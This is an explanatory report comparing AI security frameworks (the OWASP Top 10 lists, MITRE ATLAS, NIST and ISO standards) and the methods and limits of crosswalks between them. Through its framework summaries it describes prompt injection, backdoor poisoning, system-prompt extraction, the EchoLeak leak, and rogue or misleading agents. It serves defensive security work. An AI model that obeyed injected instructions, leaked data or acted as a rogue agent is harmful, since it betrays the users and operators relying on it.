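# Coverage Gaps and Crosswalks Among AI Security Testing Frameworks

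## What are the main AI security frameworks, and what is each one for?

AI security frameworks are documents that describe how attackers can harm an AI system, or what an organisation should test and have in place against them. Standards agencies, non-profit groups, industry alliances and vendors all write them. Some are lists of ten risks, others run to hundreds of safeguards, and a few are manuals of test procedures. A company that builds or buys an AI product often has to deal with several, because its customers, auditors and insurers ask about different ones. Crosswalks are tables that match the entries of one framework to those of another. They can help to find coverage gaps, which are attacks, parts of a system or kinds of system for which a framework has no entry, or has an entry but no test.

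### An example system and the attacks on it

An online shop might have a customer-service assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The shop rents the model from another company and writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that customers do not see. When a customer asks whether they can still return a kettle bought six weeks ago, the assistant's software searches the shop's documents for passages about returns and passes them to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Most RAG systems turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and keep the embeddings in a vector store.

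If the assistant can also look up the order, issue the refund and email a receipt, it is an agent, an AI system that plans and acts through tools, often with memory and its own credentials. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The shop might run one MCP server for its order records and connect to another run by a courier firm.

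Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A customer can type the instructions into the chat, or they can arrive through content the model reads, such as a product review or an attached PDF, which is called indirect injection. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing, attributes the problem to the lack of an enforced boundary between trusted and untrusted text. A database can separate commands from values, but a model receives the system prompt, the customer's message, retrieved documents and tool results as one stream of text.

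In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from or looks things up in. For example, if the shop fine-tunes its model (trains it further) on old customer chats, someone who adds doctored chats to that data may be able to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular phrase appears. Routine tests pass because the assistant works normally the rest of the time. In model extraction, the attacker sends the assistant a great many questions and trains a copy on the answers, without touching the original model's files.

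The boundaries between these attack classes are blurred. A forged returns policy in the shop's document store is poisoned data if it contains only false terms, but it becomes an indirect prompt injection if it also contains instructions to the model.

### Risk lists

The best-known frameworks are ranked or numbered lists of risks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose guidance is free, publishes three of these lists through its GenAI Security Project. OWASP's guidance is not legally binding, but Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline.

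The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is the oldest of the three. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the current edition, which is meant for developers, architects and security teams. The ranking is based mostly on a vote among practitioners and partly on incident data. The ten entries are listed below, with descriptions condensed from Respan's guide and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

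| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input in the form of text, images or audio changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data leaves through an unauthorised channel, such as an answer, a log or a tool call |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
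| LLM04 Supply Chain | An outside model, dataset or add-on carries a compromise, or is not what its publisher claims |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts training or retrieval data, or uses fine-tuning to strip out safety behaviour |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model overloads the service, runs up the bill or lets an attacker clone the model |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Wrong but credible output influences a person, a workflow or an agent's action |
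| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other text that users should not see |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search let an attacker steer the results or reach other customers' data |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

Each entry in the OWASP LLM Top 10 explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes a scenario from the Excessive Agency entry, in which a tool that only needs to read email to summarise it can also send it. An attacker who gets an injection into the mailbox can then send mail too. The remedy is to remove the sending function, run the tool with the user's own permissions and ask the user to confirm consequential actions. Security teams use the list to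 decide which risks to address first. The numbering changes between editions, so an identifier needs its year. For example, LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition.

In December 2025 OWASP added the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that their project had already covered excessive agency, but that systems that plan and act needed deeper treatment. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed. The mechanisms below come mostly from a presentation by the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*.

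| Entry | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text planted in an email, a document or another agent's output replaces the agent's goal |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses its legitimate tools in a harmful way or sequence |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent inherits or passes on credentials that carry too much authority |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A running agent loads a poisoned or fake tool, prompt or MCP server |
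| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent writes and runs unsafe code in the course of a task |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or a retrieval store steers the agent's later sessions |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault or false signal spreads through linked agents and does more harm at each step |
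| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own |

Sotiropoulos presents each risk as a mechanism, an example and an impact. For ASI03, the example is a programming assistant with a powerful GitHub access token. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent that should have had few permissions. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private repository public, which the token allows. Several entries also include a known incident. For ASI01, it is EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions got Microsoft's Copilot to leak data without the victim clicking anything.

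OWASP's third list, GenAI Data Security Risks and Mitigations, is unranked. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* describes it as a taxonomy of 21 risks that follows data through a system. Each entry contains an attack scenario, the capabilities an attacker would need, the impact, and mitigations in three tiers, from foundational to advanced. It also notes whether each mitigation applies to organisations that buy their AI, build it, or both. Some entries, such as DSGAI04 on poisoning, closely resemble entries in the other two lists. Others cover risks that the Top 10s do not list separately, such as one customer's conversation leaking into another's (DSGAI11) and data labellers seeing more of the training data than they should (DSGAI19). The shop would use this list to check where customer records could leak.

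### A model as a component and a model as an actor

OWASP has two Top 10 lists, one for LLM applications and one for agentic applications, and its 2026 LLM edition explains which list applies to what. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that this was the first time OWASP had drawn the boundary. The LLM list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application. The agentic list covers a model that has become an actor, meaning that it uses tools, remembers earlier sessions and takes actions that affect other systems.

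The shop's assistant could be either a component or an actor, depending on what it can do. If it only answers questions from the shop's documents and staff do everything else, the model is a component, and a successful injection produces a bad answer on a customer's screen. It becomes an actor once it has the refund tool and a memory of past customers, because the same injection can then lose the shop money or affect people who contact it next week. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security vendor Mend.io draws this boundary by asking of every AI component whether it can operate tools or other systems, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and which records or systems it can change, along with whatever depends on them.

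In practice, OWASP's boundary between its component and agentic lists separates deployments better than it separates risks. Excessive Agency is still on the component list, where it rose to third place, even though it concerns the tools and permissions that let a model act. The 2026 Prompt Injection entry also covers instructions that persist in memory. OWASP cross-references the agentic list where the two overlap and, according to Respan, advises reading both because many real incidents fall on the boundary between them. An organization that adds one tool at a time will also cross that boundary at no obvious point. Sotiropoulos describes a progression from simple chatbots, through chatbots with RAG and single agents with planning and memory, to networks of agents that use each other's services over the internet.

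### A technique catalogue and a taxonomy

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) starts from the attacker's side, whereas risk lists are written from the defender's. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains it as a companion to ATT&CK, its much larger catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system, and says that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox.

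An ATLAS entry describes a technique, which is something an attacker does. Each entry has an identifier, a description and a link to one or more tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting initial access or carrying data out. MITRE also records mitigations and case studies that show techniques in use. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models that companies offer as a service, lists several techniques relevant to a system like the shop's. They include AML.T0051 (LLM Prompt Injection), AML.T0054 (LLM Jailbreak, or getting a model to abandon its own safety rules), AML.T0056 (LLM Meta Prompt Extraction) and AML.T0034 (Cost Harvesting). A real attack usually uses several techniques in sequence. An attacker might first extract the assistant's system prompt to learn which tools it has, then inject an instruction that uses one of them. An analyst can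 record each of these steps with ATLAS, but not with a list of ten risks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy that defines common terms for attacks on AI so that people can tell whether they are talking about the same attack. It separates attacks on predictive AI, such as a fraud detector that labels transactions, from attacks on generative AI, such as the shop's assistant. Within each branch, it classifies attacks by the attacker's objective, the stage of the system's life, and what the attacker knows and can do. Each entry defines a class of attack, surveys the research on it, and discusses known defences and their limits. Evasion, for instance, means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it, as when a fraudster adjusts a transaction until the detector labels it legitimate.

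NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists share some contributors. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the lead author of the taxonomy (AI 100-2), also sat on the expert review board for OWASP's Agentic Top 10. Agreement between the two documents is therefore not entirely independent.

### Risk management and formal standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary and is meant for the organisation more than for the system. It covers every kind of AI risk, including unfairness and safety, and has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function is divided into short statements of outcomes the organisation should reach. Under Measure 2.7, for example, the organisation should evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system, but the statement does not name an attack. A manager at the shop would use the AI RMF to work out who is responsible for the assistant's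 risks and how the company will keep track of them.

A companion document, NIST AI 600-1, applies the AI RMF to generative AI. It describes twelve risks, suggests actions, and links each action to an outcome in the AI RMF. The risks are broad enough that "information security" covers both prompt injection and data poisoning. Others include confabulation (a model's confident false statements), data privacy and harmful bias.

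The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly issue standards that an outside auditor can certify a company against. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security of any kind, and its annex lists reference controls, which are safeguards or practices such as restricting access rights. ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for managing AI, with controls such as assessing an AI system's impact on people. Each entry in either standard is a requirement or a control, and an auditor looks for evidence that the company meets it. A certificate shows that the company has a working process for managing risk, but not that anyone has tried to trick its AI system.

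ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with attacks, covering security threats and compromises specific to AI systems. It was published as a full International Standard on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The ISO abstract, reproduced in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, describes guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating these threats throughout a system's life, and gives data poisoning and model theft as examples. When the standard was still a draft, ISO27001security expected it to spend about a page on each threat, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. People working under ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001, which set requirements, can use 27090 as a reference because it gives guidance.

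OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a 384-page online guide, lists ISO/IEC 27090 among the standards it has shaped. It sorts threats by how the attacker gets in: through inputs to the model, during development, or through conventional attacks on the running system.

### Test guides

The OWASP AI Testing Guide is the main open example of a test guide, a document that gives procedures and pass criteria for checking a system. None of the frameworks described so far is mainly a set of instructions for testing whether a given system is vulnerable. Each entry in the guide is a test. For example, AITG-APP-01 covers prompt injection and explains the test's purpose, how to carry it out, how a sound system should respond and how to fix a failure. According to Respan, the guide also covers subjects beyond security, including reliability, fairness, privacy and compliance, because OWASP believes security alone does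 not make an AI system trustworthy.

OWASP publishes a separate GenAI Red Teaming Guide for adversarial assessment, in which testers act as attackers. It divides the work into phases that cover the model, its implementation, the wider system and runtime behaviour. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) is for people still designing an agent, and gives advice on architecture, identity, access controls and assurance testing.

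### Industry and vendor documents

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, writes the AI Controls Matrix. The first version, from 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Each row states a control and which party should carry it out, since the companies that train a model, host it and build an application on it are often different. The shop could use the matrix to see which safeguards it can leave to its model supplier and which it has to handle itself.

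AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures them. Its requirements are grouped under headings that include security, safety, reliability and accountability. Some require technical testing by an outside party, so certification involves attempts to break the agent as well as a review of paperwork. The standard is meant for buyers and insurers who want to know whether they can rely on a particular agent.

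Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) began in 2023 as six general principles, such as extending an organisation's existing security practices to its AI systems. Google later added a risk map. Each entry describes a risk, where in the system it arises, the controls against it, and whether responsibility lies with the model's creator or the company that uses it. Thoughtworks suggests pairing SAIF, for controls, with ATLAS, for threats.

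### Why the entries do not line up

Suppose a planted product review gets a shop's AI assistant to send a refund to a stranger. OWASP's lists would include the weaknesses, which are that the model took instructions from outside text and had permission to pay out money. ATLAS would describe the attacker's action. The AI RMF would list an outcome, that the company evaluates its system's security. ISO/IEC 27001 would include a control on access rights, and the AI Testing Guide would include a test procedure. Because these entries are different kinds of things, matching "prompt injection" to "access rights" can mean only that the control helps with the risk. Here, it would limit what a fooled assistant can pay out but wouldn't stop the assistant from being fooled. The same control would help just as much with Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure, so it would be matched to those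 too.

The entries also differ in scope. OWASP's list is limited to ten entries, and in 2026 OWASP broadened existing ones instead of adding new ones because, according to Respan, narrow new categories would have fragmented the list. Unbounded Consumption therefore covers overload, runaway cost and model cloning. ATLAS lists these as separate techniques: Denial of ML Service, Cost Harvesting and Exfiltration via ML Inference API. A company that has addressed only one of the three can still claim a match with the OWASP entry.

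A crosswalk shows which entries have no counterpart in another document, but not why. Some are missing because the other document has a different purpose. A catalogue of attackers' techniques has no reason to include misinformation, which a model can produce without an attacker, or the regulatory violations in OWASP's data security list, which are not attacks. Other gaps are harder to justify. *From Models to Services* finds that NIST's generative AI profile does not list resource abuse as a risk, although OWASP, MITRE and the CSA all do. The profile is itself a document about risks, so a difference in purpose does not explain the omission.

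## How is a crosswalk made, and what does a match prove?

To say that NIST's generative AI profile omits resource abuse, someone has to compare its risks with those in other documents and decide what counts as a match. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) give NIST's guidance for this work in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it mainly for mappings to NIST's own publications, but expect the method to work for other documents too. They complain that many existing mappings record only that two entries are related. If a table puts "identity governance" next to "account management", a reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent, whether they overlap or whether one is a prerequisite for the other.

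### Choosing what to compare

Scarfone and colleagues ask the people who make a crosswalk to start by writing down its purpose. That includes who will use it and why, which kinds of entry it compares, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. The manager of an online shop might want to know which ISO/IEC 27001 controls would help against prompt injection, which is on the OWASP list. An auditor might want to know whether the shop's ISO certificate is enough to answer a customer's questions about that list. The manager and the auditor need different tables, even though both compare the same two documents.

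Mappers also have to specify which edition of each framework they use, because identifiers such as OWASP's LLM06 can change meaning between editions. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) maps 31 security documents, including MITRE ATLAS and the 2025 OWASP LLM list, to a single model of software security work. Several of those documents had newer editions by the time the paper came out. The text of a framework can also be hard to obtain. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI coding tool, matches its controls to seventeen frameworks. It includes a warning that the ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers come from secondary summaries, because the standard is behind a paywall.

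A mapper must next choose the unit of comparison. SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, groups about a thousand controls into 20 families. Matching a product's functions to the families is quick but gives users little information, while matching them to every control may take too long to be practical. Similarly, a mapper can treat OWASP's Unbounded Consumption as one entry or split it into overload, runaway cost and model cloning.

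Then someone has to judge the pairs. A list of 10 risks and a catalogue of 50 controls, for example, would make 500 pairs, most of them plainly unrelated. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table that included every tenuous one would lose its value. This suits readers looking for help, but it makes the crosswalk less useful for finding gaps, because an empty cell may mean that the mapper found no relation, left out a weak one, or never looked. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's public catalogue of crosswalks, which has a field for whether a crosswalk covers every element of the document it maps to a NIST publication. Farinha also records a reason for each entry that falls outside the model.

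Large crosswalks depend on shortcuts. About half of the rows Farinha mapped inherited their match from a parent entry or section instead of being judged individually. Some mappers now use language models. *AspisAI* (2026), a design for monitoring compliance with several standards, lets a model propose links. The software accepts a link only if both identifiers exist, the type of relation is permitted, and the link is consistent with references NIST has published. These checks should catch invented control numbers, but the last one helps only where experts have already mapped related documents.

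### Types of relation

NIST uses the term "concept crosswalk" for the simplest kind of table, which shows only that two entries are related. For closer comparisons, Scarfone and colleagues offer two more detailed styles. One uses five relations from set theory, and the other is built around the word "supports". The examples below are invented and concern the shop's assistant.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Entry A | Entry B |
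|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B are the same, though the wording may differ | Log every tool call | Keep a record of each use of a tool |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | Log the assistant's refunds | Log everything the assistant does |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | Log everything the assistant does | Log the assistant's refunds |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, but each has content that the other lacks | Log all refunds, including those by staff | Log everything the assistant does |
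| No relationship | A and B have no content in common | Log all refunds | Encrypt the backups |
| Supports | A helps to achieve B, in whole or in part | Log all refunds | Detect fraudulent refunds |

A mapper who uses the five set relations also has to state a rationale, which can be the wording of the two entries, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out. The choice of rationale can change which relation applies. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has an outcome about managing identities and credentials for authorised "devices, users, and processes", and its Privacy Framework has the same sentence with "individuals" in place of "users". The two entries intersect when compared by wording but are equal when compared by meaning, provided that "users" in the first framework means the same as "individuals" in the second.

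"Supports" is a weaker claim than the set relations because the two entries need not share any content. Mappers can make it more precise by adding one of three properties. A cap on refunds is an "example of" a way to limit the damage from a hijacked assistant, since there are other ways to do that. Logging refunds is "integral to" reviewing them every month, because the review requires the log. Listing the assistant's tools "precedes" removing the ones it doesn't need. The same style also has labels for identical, equivalent and contradictory entries.

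A risk and a control are different kinds of things, so they can never be equal. To relate prompt injection to a control on access rights, a mapper has to turn the risk into a goal, such as limiting the damage from prompt injection, and then record that the control supports that goal. Farinha had to do much the same with attack patterns, linking each to the objective whose controls would prevent it. Any crosswalk from OWASP's risks to a list of controls therefore consists of "supports" relations, whether or not its makers use the word.

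Even a precise relation doesn't specify how much two entries share. Entries that intersect may overlap almost completely or only slightly. Keller and colleagues let mappers score the strength of a relation, but the score is optional and subjective, and NIST prescribes no method for assigning it. *CYBERFORT* (2026), a platform that helps small companies comply with EU law, stores a fuller record of each match, with its mapping type, coverage level, kind of evidence, owner and review status. It then classifies each requirement as fully covered, partially covered, not covered, not applicable or in need of review.

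### When judges disagree

Scarfone and colleagues recommend that mappers start with a representative sample and have other experts review it before continuing, which reduces the effect of one person's bias. They also want a written reason for every relation. Researchers often have two people judge the same material separately, then discuss their differences until they agree. The discussion can reveal unclear definitions, but the published table will show complete agreement however much the judges disagreed at first. Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan (2025), in *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®'s Mitigations*, joke that their final results have perfect consensus because "otherwise an author would not be an author".

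Agreement measured before the discussion is more informative, but only when compared with the level expected by chance. Suppose two judges each find 12 links among the 500 pairs of invented risks and controls, with none in common. They still agree that 476 pairs are unrelated, so their raw agreement is 95%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is slightly below zero.

Farinha found a similar problem in earlier work on AppSec Core. Besides the matches that Farinha reviewed by hand, software had linked entries with similar texts. Earlier papers reported that these automatic links agreed with outside references for 97% to 100% of items. An item counted as agreeing if any of its links fell in the same broad domain as any of its partner's links. There were ten domains, and a typical item's links covered about half of them. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, the agreement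 was still 97% to 98%. A stricter measure, which required both items in a pair to have the same closest objective, gave only 10% to 20%.

The matches reviewed by hand did better. Farinha had given both entries the same main objective in 43% of the pairs that a NIST document listed as related, compared with 9% of shuffled pairs. Farinha also checked 30 links of each kind and judged 17% of the hand-reviewed links and 63% of the automatic ones to be wrong. Both samples were small, and Farinha, the only judge, had also made the mappings and written the manual on which the model is based. Nobody has yet measured how much a second expert would agree.

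The problem remains when language models do the judging. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) describes a method in which models score how similar two AI safety documents are in each of 15 categories of activity. The two models' scores differed from each other and from those of human annotators. The researchers want a larger human evaluation that analyzes how well the annotators agree, since without one it is hard to say how much of the difference is the models' error.

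### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of one framework's entries that have a match in another. Suppose a mapper has compared the 10 invented risks with the 50 controls and recorded 12 links, each between a risk and a control that helps with it. Some risks and controls appear in more than one link, so the 12 links involve 8 different risks and 9 different controls.

| Question | Calculation | Coverage |
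|---|---|---|
| How many risks have at least one matching control? | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| How many controls match at least one risk? | 9 of 50 | 18% |
| How many risks do the controls wholly address? | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The first two results come from counting the same 12 links in opposite directions. A company that sells the control catalogue could advertise the 80%, while a critic could cite the 18%. The low figure isn't necessarily a fault, since the other 41 controls may deal with things the risk list was never meant to include, such as door locks and staff contracts.

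The figure drops from 80% to 30% when a match requires a control that addresses the whole risk. Five of the eight matched risks have a control that addresses only part of the risk. For example, a cap on refunds limits how much a fooled assistant can pay out but doesn't stop it from leaking an address.

Coverage also depends on how finely the mapper divides the risks. If the mapper splits each of the ten risks into three narrower ones, and each of the 12 links goes to a different one, coverage is 12 of 30, or 40%, although neither document has changed. Coverage counts every entry equally, so a catalogue that matches nine of OWASP's ten LLM risks scores 90% even if the missing one is prompt injection.

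### Why matches cannot be chained

Many pairs of documents have no crosswalk, and joining two existing crosswalks to fill the gap can produce a misleading match. Suppose one crosswalk matches prompt injection to a control called "input validation", which means checking input before using it. Another matches input validation to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Joining the two matches prompt injection to SQL injection, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the standard defence against SQL injection works against both.

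In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why comparing the two is dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from user-supplied values, so the database never runs a value as a command. A language model has no equivalent, since it takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. Blocking known phrases doesn't solve this either, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises developers to restrict what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

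Both original matches were reasonable, since checking input helps against SQL injection and may stop some crude prompt injections, but sharing a control doesn't make two attacks alike. Overlap doesn't carry over either. "Log all refunds" overlaps with "log everything the assistant does", which overlaps with "keep copies of all emails to customers", yet the first and last have nothing in common. In set theory, "equal" and "subset of" do carry over, but in a crosswalk they do so only if every link uses the same rationale and the same editions. Scarfone and colleagues also warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C, because each crosswalk has its own purpose and assumptions.

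Chained matches can still be useful as leads. NIST's online catalogue generates them automatically by joining two documents through a NIST publication that both map to. Keller and colleagues give an example that starts from a requirement in SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information. The requirement maps to a control on keeping an inventory of system components, which maps to four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. An analyst can start with those four outcomes instead of reading the whole framework. Keller and colleagues say these matches are neither verified nor authoritative, and that even when the relation is "equal", implementing one entry doesn't imply compliance with the other.

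Errors also accumulate along a chain of mappings. For *SMSI*, a student project, Radaideh and Khreis (2026) built software that maps known software flaws to ATT&CK attack techniques, and those techniques to NIST controls. A language model's first guess at the technique was right for 52% of 419 flaws. Anyone who relied on that guess alone would start from the wrong technique nearly half the time, and even a perfect crosswalk from techniques to controls couldn't correct the error. Radaideh and Khreis treat the links from flaws to techniques as hypotheses for an analyst to check.

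### From attack reports to missing safeguards

A comparison of two documents can't reveal a safeguard that both of them lack. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limitation by starting from three real attacks on the software supply chain, the outside code and tools that go into a program. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malware into a company's software while it was being built. The Log4j attack exploited a flaw in a widely used logging component. In the XZ Utils attack, someone spent years gaining the trust of a volunteer project and then planted a backdoor in its code.

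Two researchers independently coded 106 reports on these attacks and matched each event to a technique in ATT&CK. They found 114 techniques, 12 of which appeared in all three attacks. The next step was to link techniques to safeguards, for which the team used an existing list of 73 tasks compiled from ten supply chain frameworks. With ATT&CK's 203 techniques, that made 14,819 possible pairs. The team looked for links in four ways:

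- chaining existing crosswalks, which gave 2,534 candidates
- asking a language model about each pair, which gave 2,259
- matching the tasks to ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, which gave 548
- collecting measures that the attack reports described or recommended, which gave 296

After removing duplicates, the team had 4,366 candidate links and kept the 235 that at least three methods had found. Even if all 235 were chained links, this removed more than nine in ten of the chained candidates. Some of those removed may have been correct, because two of the methods produced only a few hundred candidates each, and a link could be kept only if at least one of those two had found it.

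Hamer and colleagues then scored each task by multiplying the number of attacks by the number of techniques it helps against. Role-based access control, which gives people only the permissions their job needs, scored highest with 90 points. System monitoring got 87, and boundary protection, such as firewalls, got 75. All three are ordinary security measures that aren't specific to supply chains.

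For each framework, the team calculated two percentages, which they call coverage and completeness. Coverage is the share of the framework's tasks that help against the attack. Completeness is the share of all helpful tasks that the framework contains. The table shows both percentages for four of the frameworks and the SolarWinds attack.

| Framework | Main subject | Its tasks that help | Helpful tasks that it contains |
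|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161 | Supply chain risk management | 57% | 68% |
| SSDF | Secure software development | 51% | 51% |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | Automated checks of open-source projects | 67% | 16% |
| SLSA | Protecting the software build | 50% | 8% |

The two directions can give very different results, as SLSA shows. Three of its six tasks help against SolarWinds, but Hamer and colleagues count 37 helpful tasks in all. They attribute SLSA's low coverage to version 1.0, which dropped some earlier tasks. Of the 34 helpful tasks that SLSA lacks, they recommend adding only one, which fits its focus on build integrity. Across all three attacks, no single framework had more than 71% of the helpful tasks.

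Three helpful tasks were missing from all ten frameworks: supporting the open-source projects that a company depends on, for example with money or paid staff; running automated scanners in every environment where people write, build, test or run the software; and setting up partnerships for responding to attacks. Running scanners ranked fifth of all the tasks, with 27 points. Two of the researchers checked the text of the ten frameworks to make sure the tasks were missing there and not just from the compiled list. The people who compiled the list agreed with the findings, but Laurie Williams worked on both the list and the study, so their agreement is not fully independent. The links themselves rest on judgement rather than trials, and the team leaves the question of how well the tasks work to later research.

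### Comparing a law with a list of mitigations

Ruohonen and colleagues compared the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a law on the security of products that connect to a network, with the mitigations in MITRE ATT&CK. They sorted the law's essential requirements into 12 groups and allowed each mitigation to match only one requirement, the "most representative and illuminating" one. They matched 41 of the 44 mitigations for companies (93%). The three without a match were a threat intelligence platform, a separate communication channel for use during an incident, and user training. No mitigation matched the law's requirements on data minimisation, data erasure or vulnerability coordination.

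User training has no match in the law because the law covers products, and training is an organisation's job. Deleting personal data has no match in ATT&CK because deletion protects people's privacy, while ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do.

The high coverage partly reflects the method. One of the law's requirements concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three classic aims of information security, and almost any safeguard serves at least one of them. The researchers agreed to use this requirement only when nothing else fitted, but it still meant that few mitigations could go unmatched. They recorded only four disagreements over matches between the two documents, but the first author had made all the matches before the other two reviewed them, and people who see an answer first are more likely to accept it. The reviewers raised five more objections about relations within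 the same document, which the team took as a sign that its matching rules were too restrictive.

### Are crosswalks worth having?

The practical case for crosswalks is strong. Keller and colleagues write that without them, people copy two documents into a spreadsheet and search for similar passages, each person reaches somewhat different results, and the next organisation repeats the work. A crosswalk lets people reuse that work, and sometimes the evidence too. In Farinha's model, a single log can serve as evidence for six of the seven objectives on identity and access. A shared vocabulary also makes some findings possible. Hamer and colleagues could show that ten frameworks lacked the same three tasks only because someone had already mapped all ten to one list.

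People can mistake a match for proof of security, a misreading that Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) sum up in their slides as "99% Coverage = 99% Secure". In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, they studied products that watch computers for signs of attack. Organisations increasingly judge their security by the share of ATT&CK techniques they cover, and vendors use the figure in their marketing. But Virkud and colleagues found that products covering the same technique don't consistently cover the same real threats. A technique can take many forms, and a product may detect one and miss another.

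AI governance documents also differ in legal force, which makes them harder to match. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 (a certifiable standard), NIST's AI RMF (a voluntary framework) and the EU AI Act (a law). Most existing crosswalks match their controls but pay too little attention to differences in legal status, in who has to comply and in what each document means by risk. As a result, a match can fail without anyone noticing, and a company might satisfy the ISO control and still break the law.

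A crosswalk's benefits and dangers mostly come from different uses. A wrong match does little harm if people use the crosswalk to find relevant passages and then read them, but it can do a lot of harm if they rely on the percentage without checking the matches. Reusing audit evidence carries a risk somewhere between the two. An auditor who has already checked access rights at the shop for ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse much of that work to answer a customer's questions about Excessive Agency. But if the earlier check covered only staff accounts, the auditor still has to find out what the assistant's refund tool is allowed to do.

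## Which crosswalks exist, and what do they show when one risk is traced through them?

OWASP has published three crosswalks that start from its own risk lists. The largest is the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), an online tool released in September. The second is an appendix to its 2026 LLM Top 10, and the third maps its agentic list to AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents. NIST publishes crosswalks from its AI RMF to ISO standards, including ISO/IEC 42001.

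| Crosswalk | Size | What a match connects |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's online crosswalk | 51 risks, 25 frameworks | A risk with the controls that address it |
| Appendix to the 2026 LLM Top 10 | 10 risks, 9 frameworks | A risk with a technique, weakness, outcome, control or other risk |
| OWASP's AIUC-1 crosswalk | 10 agentic risks, one standard | A risk with a requirement, in either direction |
| NIST's AI RMF crosswalks | Two documents at a time | An outcome with a related part of a standard |

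### The online crosswalk

Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's work on data security, created the online crosswalk. According to OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, an April 2026 description of the project, it had 67 files, each pairing one OWASP list with one framework and giving the framework's controls for every risk on the list. The LLM and agentic lists, with ten risks each, had 23 files apiece, and the data security list, with 21 risks, had 21 files. That makes 901 combinations of a risk and a framework, and a single combination may need several controls.

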